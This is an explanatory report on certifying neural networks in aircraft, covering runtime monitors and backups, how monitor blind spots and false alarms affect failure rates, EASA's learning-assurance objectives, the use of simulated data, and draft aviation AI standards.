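The presentation doesn't report how many runs, missed errors or false alarms there were, so the trials demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure its reliability. The chosen defect also suited the monitors, since the position of the sun changes a camera image but has no effect on GPS velocity. Worn paint or tyre marks over the centreline would be a harder test, because they could mislead both the network and the edge detection that corrects the GPS position.

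Stopping is a simple backup on the ground, but an aircraft in flight needs a different one. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration with collision avoidance. A network and a conventional planner each proposed an escape route, and the monitor predicted whether each route would keep the aircraft far enough from the intruding aircraft. The team again included a deliberately defective network. But both predictions used the same forecast of the intruder's path, so both routes could become unsafe if the intruder turned unexpectedly.

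### When the monitor shares the network's blind spots

Suppose a network makes 10⁻³ dangerous errors per hour and its monitor misses 1 per cent of them. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any error, the rate of undetected errors is

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is the target for a major failure condition. Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare in a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of these and 1 per cent of the rest:

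10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The rate is eleven times as high. A better monitor of the same kind would hardly help, because even if it caught all the other errors, the rate would still be 10⁻⁴.

Flight tests can't easily rule out such a shared cause. By the rule of three, a monitor must catch about 300 errors without a miss to show that it misses at most 1 per cent. At 10⁻³ errors per hour, the developer would have to fly for 300,000 hours to collect them. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour directly takes just as long, so the monitor saves no flight testing unless the developer provokes errors. The TaxiNet team did this, but such tests cover only the causes that someone thought of.

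Developers can easily induce errors in a simulator and use the results to tune the monitor. If they use the same simulator in which the network was trained, anything it leaves out, such as raindrops on the lens, will be missing from both the network's training data and the data used to tune the monitor.

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) trained a monitor for TaxiNet. They ran 500 simulations in X-Plane and recorded when the aircraft strayed too far from the centreline. From these records, a program learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that predicted such deviations a few steps ahead. The first version used the weather, time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors.

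With this monitor in place, the simulated aircraft still left the runway in many runs because a long stretch of black skid marks hid the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers. After the researchers added skid marks to its inputs, the monitor switched to the backup on that stretch and then returned control to TaxiNet.

The researchers could find this blind spot because X-Plane draws skid marks, but it would have been easy to overlook. The 2020 study of TaxiNet had included an artificial tyre mark among its test conditions, but dropped it because it had a negligible effect on the network. The long stretch of marks evidently mattered much more than a single mark.

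Like the network, the learned monitor has to generalise. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division of time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations, most of which cannot have occurred in 500 simulations. On a real aircraft, the monitor would also need a way to detect skid marks. If another vision network did this, that network would need its own safety argument.

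### How much credit a monitor deserves

Supporters of runtime assurance want to base the safety claim on the monitor and backup. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a developer could then use functions that cannot meet DO-178C, and improve them after certification without repeating most of the approval work. If the monitor keeps the aircraft within safe limits whatever the network commands, the sim-to-real gap affects only how often the backup takes over. This argument is strongest when a simple measurement reveals the danger and a simple manoeuvre removes it, as in the F-16 system. It also works for the safety nets around collision-avoidance networks, where a table already gives the right answers.

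The network's own reliability still matters when it has a monitor. The calculation above assumed 10⁻³ errors per hour, and the developer needs evidence for that figure. If the network might make an error every hour, the monitor could miss no more than one error in 100,000 to reach the same 10⁻⁵ per hour. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed function, and aviation authorities do not automatically relax a network's assurance requirements because it has a monitor.

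Critics of the approach also point to false alarms, which can be dangerous themselves because each one relies on the backup. Let *λ* be the network's error rate, *m* the share of errors that the monitor misses or catches too late, *f* the rate of false alarms, and *r* the probability that the backup fails when it takes over. The rate of dangerous outcomes is then roughly

*λm* + (*λ* + *f*)*r*

Suppose the network fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour (*λ*), the monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures (*m*) and raises one false alarm every five hours (*f*), and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses. The combined failure rate is then about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and 95 per cent of it comes from backup failures after false alarms. A more sensitive monitor would miss fewer network failures but raise more false alarms, so it could make the aircraft less safe.

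Torfah and colleagues trained their monitor to raise more false alarms so that it would miss fewer excursions. This tradeoff is reasonable if the backup is reliable, but they warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms. In the example, a pilot would get 200 false alarms for every real error.

The hardest objection to answer is that conventional programs may not be able to stand in for a vision network. A conventional program can brake an aircraft, but if one could reliably find a runway in a camera image, there would be little need for the network. Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers could define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself, and in 2023 still described vision as one of the hardest functions to assure.

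Paul and colleagues analyse a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown, using three cameras that each have their own network. Filters reject unfamiliar images before they reach the networks, and a network gives no output when its image is rejected. This prevents some wrong answers, but if all three networks stop giving outputs, the aircraft may lose alignment, which the study classes as catastrophic. Fog or glare can affect every camera at once, so this could happen even when the filters work as designed.

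A runway finder used during the approach has an easier task, because the aircraft can climb away and try again until shortly before touchdown. This backup works without a view of the runway but needs fuel. If the same fog covers every airport within reach, the aircraft will eventually have to land by some other means, such as radio guidance from the ground.

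## What certification authorities accept as evidence

An aviation authority decides how much testing a network on the avionics computer, flying it and adding a monitor count towards certification. EASA has published a long list of objectives for machine learning, while the FAA has so far decided what evidence to accept project by project.

EASA listed its objectives for developers in March 2024, in Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA can refer to these objectives in individual certification projects, although they are not law, and they indicate what it is likely to ask for. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method EASA expects to accept.

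The levels in the title describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person, who makes every decision and carries it out. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3 it acts under remote supervision or none. A runway finder that marks the runway on the pilot's display would be Level 1, and one that sends its output to the autopilot would probably be Level 2. The letters A to E are a separate scale for how serious a failure would be.

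### The W-shaped process

EASA calls the extra work learning assurance. A developer has to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second dip, making a W. On the first descent, the developer writes requirements for the network, defines its operational design domain, prepares the data and trains the network. The developer verifies the trained model at the middle peak, converts it into the inference model on the second descent, and verifies that model on the avionics computer on the final ascent.

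The middle peak of the W makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If a runway finder detects 99.5 per cent of runways on the workstation and 97 per cent on board, something went wrong in the conversion. The W has no similar step for transfer from simulation, which depends mostly on the data objectives.

| Link | Main objectives in Issue 2 |
|---|---|
| Performance | Limit the expected loss of performance on new inputs (LM-04, LM-14); measure performance on test data (LM-09); test stability and robustness (LM-12, LM-13) |
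| Implementation | Justify every change to the trained model (IMP-04, IMP-06); compare computers (IMP-07); test the inference model (IMP-08 to IMP-11) |
| Transfer | Define the operating conditions (DA-03); collect data that cover and represent them (DM-01, DM-07, DM-08) |

### Complete data and representative data

EASA wants the data to be complete, covering the whole operational design domain, and representative, containing each condition in the right proportion.

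One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Suppose a developer divides landing approaches into 10 ranges of distance, 4 of vertical angle, 8 of sideways angle, 4 times of day, 4 kinds of cloud, 3 of rain and 3 states of the runway surface. The number of boxes is

10 × 4 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 46,080

The 14,433 training images in the first LARD collection could cover less than a third of the combinations of operating conditions, even with one image for each. A simulator could generate images for every combination in a few days, but this coverage would not show that conditions such as rain look realistic in the images.

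For representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests on simple quantities such as altitude or time of day. These tests can miss rare conditions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest difference between the expected and observed cumulative distributions. At the usual 5 per cent level it raises an objection only if this difference exceeds about

1.36 / √*n*

for *n* independent examples, which is 0.136 for 100 approaches. If low sun occurs on 1 per cent of approaches and the test set contains none, the difference is only 0.01 and the data pass. They would pass for good reason, since a fair sample of 100 approaches has a 37 per cent chance of containing no low sun.

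The two demands also conflict, because a representative data set contains very few rare conditions and adding enough of them makes it unrepresentative. A developer can meet both demands with importance sampling, but a simulator can't supply the evidence for the sampling weights.

EASA acknowledges that checking completeness usually takes a great deal of expert judgement. It also lists errors that the developer should look for, two of which apply directly to simulated images. One is bias from using different cameras in development and in service, and a virtual camera with a perfect lens is an extreme example. The other is error from collecting all the data from a single source, which is a reason to use more than one simulator.

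The final check on the trained model should cover all pairs of operating parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 45 pairs of parameters and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of ranges, compared with almost ten million full combinations. Testing these pairs is manageable, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and worn paint are present together.

### The status of simulated data

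Issue 2 allows developers to add synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors when their real data are incomplete or unrepresentative. It sets no limit on the share of synthetic data used for training. EASA is stricter about the test set, which "should be ideally collected from real data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate". It gives the example of data at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres within which the aircraft can fly safely.

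A developer could therefore train a runway finder entirely on rendered images and still follow this guidance, but should test it mainly on photographs. A developer could argue for an exception, because the sentence contains the words "ideally" and "where appropriate" and belongs to a means of compliance, to which developers may propose alternatives. Even so, a developer with only rendered test images would have to explain why real ones were not needed. The 50 video frames used to test the first runway sign classifier are unlikely to be enough.

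EASA makes one exception, which allows the test set for a surrogate network to be "exclusively composed of data produced from a high-fidelity model". The model's developers still have to show that it is accurate enough to copy.

In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data point with the training and validation sets. This is a weak condition for video, because neighbouring frames can still be split between the sets, as some of Daedalean's were. Assigning each flight or airport to only one set is safer. EASA also warns that if a developer changes the data or the training because of poor test results, the old test set may no longer be valid. The developer may then need new photographs, whereas a rendered test set is easy to replace.

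### Bounds on performance with new inputs

Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". These are learning-theory bounds of the kind that Vidot and colleagues describe. They limit the generalisation gap *G*, the difference between the error measured in development and the error expected in service. One formula in the concept paper, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*, is

*G* < √( (*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N* )

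where *N* is the number of training examples and *d*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit.

One of the small collision-avoidance networks has 13,305 weights and biases. If *d* is roughly the same number, which is a guess, then with a million independent training examples and *δ* = 0.05 the formula gives *G* < 0.26. A network with an error rate of 1 per cent in training could then have an error rate of up to 27 per cent in service. To reduce *G* to one percentage point, the developer would need about 1.6 billion independent examples. Vision networks often have millions of weights, so their limits would be far looser. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

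As an interim solution, EASA suggests calculating a bound from a large test set, without reference to the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on *n* independent test examples by no more than

√( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

with probability 1 − *δ*. For 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, this is 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. That is useful for checking whether a detector finds 95 per cent of runway signs, but it is nowhere near the 10⁻⁵ per hour of a major failure condition.

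A bound calculated from rendered test images covers only other images from the same renderer. Meeting this objective is therefore evidence about real flight only when the test data are real, as EASA prefers.

The network must also be stable, meaning that small changes in its input, such as sensor noise, do not greatly change its output. EASA wants evidence of this across the whole operational design domain, and tests of robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The developer should also test the network on inputs from outside the domain and inputs designed to make it fail. EASA considers formal methods promising for this work but says they currently seem limited to small regions around individual inputs.

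### The training environment

Objective LM-03 requires the developer to document what credit it seeks from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. For example, if the developer uses an accuracy score calculated by the training software, a bug in the scoring program could hide a dangerous weakness. The training environment matters much less if the developer repeats all the measurements on the avionics computer with separate software.

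*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, states a similar principle for tools that use AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It does need qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without such a check.

Issue 2 describes the training environment in terms of hardware and software, and it is not clear that this includes a flight simulator. This makes little difference for a vision network, because the simulator is a source of data and the data objectives apply. The developer has to be able to trace each image to its source and reproduce every processing step, which in practice should mean recording the simulator's version, its settings and the runway coordinates.

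The question matters much more for a policy, because a mistake in the simulated physics affects both the data the policy learns from and how the simulator scores it. EASA left reinforcement learning out of Issue 2 and postponed it to the next version.

### From the trained model to the avionics computer

EASA's objectives for implementation are more specific. The developer first writes down how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, and sets limits on memory, delay and worst-case execution time. For each conversion or optimisation, the developer must also describe the tools used and check the effect.

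Pruning and quantisation belong to the learning phase if they can change the network's behaviour, so the developer has to assess them before verifying the trained model. During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave behaviour and performance unchanged within the agreed tolerances. Its examples are choosing the arithmetic, such as fixed-point, and using the Winograd method to calculate convolutions.

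EASA judges a method by its effect on the network, so a developer can't assume that a listed method is harmless. Jia and Rinard found the most counterexamples with the Winograd method, and switching to 8-bit integers is also a choice of arithmetic.

The developer must then compare the computer used for training with the one used to verify the inference model, including their mathematical libraries. EASA waives this requirement if the developer verifies all the model's properties on the target computer. Developers therefore have good reason to test on the target, since explaining every numerical difference between a graphics processor and an avionics processor could take longer than rerunning the test set.

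The applicant has to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model. EASA asks for at least two set-ups: one with the network and its supporting software on the target computer, and one with the same system connected to representative interfaces and sensors. The second resembles a hardware-in-the-loop run and could reveal images that arrive late or values in the wrong units.

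EASA mostly applies its existing guidance on software, electronic hardware and multicore processors to the program and the chip. It says graphics processors and similar accelerators will need new guidance because the existing documents don't account for some of their features, such as the very complex interference between programs running on them.

The objectives also determine what a developer has to repeat after a change. If a network moves to a new avionics computer, EASA expects no change to the training but applies the implementation objectives again. To use a function approved for one airport at another, the developer has to revisit the data and verify the network again. Daedalean's poor results on completely new runways support this rule.

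### Limits on criticality and learning method

EASA does not yet accept every network that could meet these objectives. It will initially accept supervised networks only up to level C, and networks trained by unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only up to level D. It does not accept networks that keep learning in service.

EASA also says that developers should not use the surrounding system to justify a lower assurance level for any item within an "AI/ML constituent". This term covers the network and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues relied on such a reduction for their Level C runway sign classifier, which combines two Level D networks. On a strict reading, each network would need Level C.

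The same refusal limits the benefit of a runtime monitor. Even with a Level A monitor and backup, an applicant could not assign a lower level to the network in a Level A function, and EASA does not accept networks at Level A. The monitor may still be necessary for safety, and EASA treats mitigation of remaining risk as one of the four building blocks of its framework.

Applied to networks like those described earlier, the limits in Issue 2 have the following effect:

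| Type of network | Position under Issue 2 |
|---|---|
| Surrogate for an advisory function at Level D | Within the limits, and the test data may be entirely simulated |
| Vision network for runway signs at Level C | Within the limits, but each network needs Level C and the test data should be mainly real |
| Surrogate for a collision-avoidance table | Outside the limits if its failure would be hazardous or catastrophic |
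| Runway alignment at Level A | Outside the limits |
| Attitude policy trained by reinforcement learning | Not covered |
| Controller that learns in flight | Not accepted |

EASA attributes these restrictions to limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for the hardest objectives. The ceiling also happens to match what testing can achieve, since Level C is the only one of the three strictest targets that a fleet of 100 aircraft could support within a few years.

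### European rules in preparation

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal also responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets general requirements for high-risk AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

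On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Developers of reinforcement learning policies now have their first draft guidance from EASA, but a draft concept paper gives them much less certainty than a rule would.

In Issue 2, EASA says that assurance should concentrate on whether the "data or scenarios" used in development are correct, complete and representative. For a policy, this principle suggests that the training simulator will have to meet much the same requirements that Imrie and colleagues set, since they treat the simulator as the data set. A developer who collects evidence now that the simulator meets them is unlikely to waste the effort, whatever the final wording.

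Issue 3 may also allow exceptions to the refusal to lower assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required level by one step. A special board would decide each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a fixed minimum. The post is a secondary account of a draft, so developers should not base their plans on the proposal.

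If the proposal is adopted, a developer would have to prove a net benefit by comparing accidents with and without the network. Accidents are too rare to compare in flight tests, so developers would need to use simulation in a new way. A simulator might predict that a network prevents ten accidents for each one it causes, but if the simulator leaves out the conditions in which the network does worst, it overstates the benefit and understates the harm. The post also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real service to gather data. These would provide real inputs for the comparison, but the network's commands would have no effect, so the data would not show where the network would have taken the aircraft.

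*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify tools or processes for meeting its objectives, so how to meet them remains an open question. The paper proposes a set of tools and processes that starts from a description of how the system will operate and works towards the network's operational design domain. Leaving much of the method to developers suits a field that changes quickly, but two developers could meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

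### The draft industry standard

An industry standard could make the evidence more uniform. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is preparing one with its American counterpart SAE. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists it as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026.

The first edition of the standard is meant for networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, in functions at Level C and below. This is close to EASA's limit. The first edition does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard for 30 June 2027, and supporting information and use cases are due the same day. A developer who starts work in January 2027 may therefore have the standard for six months before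 its worked examples are available.

Once the standard is published, each authority must still recognise it before it becomes acceptable as evidence. EASA intends to use the group's work to complete its means of compliance.

The FAA has objected that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the network used in flight. Suppose a developer trains two networks with the same data and the same well-documented process, but with different random starting weights. Both might find 99 per cent of runways in the test set, while one fails whenever there is a river beside the runway. The process records would be nearly identical, so only an examination of the finished networks could tell them apart.

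The first argument for process evidence is that no affordable number of test flights can show that a failure rate is very low. Records of where the data came from can also reveal gaps that no test covers, such as a lack of photographs taken at dusk. Authorities also rely on process evidence for conventional software.

That comparison is limited because nobody can trace a network's weights to its requirements. The FAA's point is therefore strongest for networks that learn from images, whose requirements are mostly contained in the data. The two sides have less to disagree about with a surrogate network, because the developer can compare the finished network with the table it approximates. EASA's objectives combine both kinds of evidence, using process records for the first half of the W and repeated tests of the inference model for the second.

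### Issue papers and approvals

The FAA works out its requirements in issue papers, which let it fit the evidence it requires to the network's function. But other developers cannot be sure the FAA will treat their own networks the same way.

Of the civil projects described so far, the Collins cruise-level adviser has got furthest in this process, with an agreement at Level D. It copies an existing algorithm, so it does not show how many real photographs the FAA would want for a runway finder.

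EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with features that existing rules do not cover. A project under a special condition is not yet an approved product. EASA does not say in this statement which functions are involved, what their assurance levels are or how much of the evidence comes from simulation.

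Issue 2 also includes Daedalean's landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing as examples on which EASA partly tried out its objectives. They show that developers can work with EASA's guidance on realistic systems. Neither example is an approval, and a developer who cites one as a precedent would still have to produce evidence for its own network.
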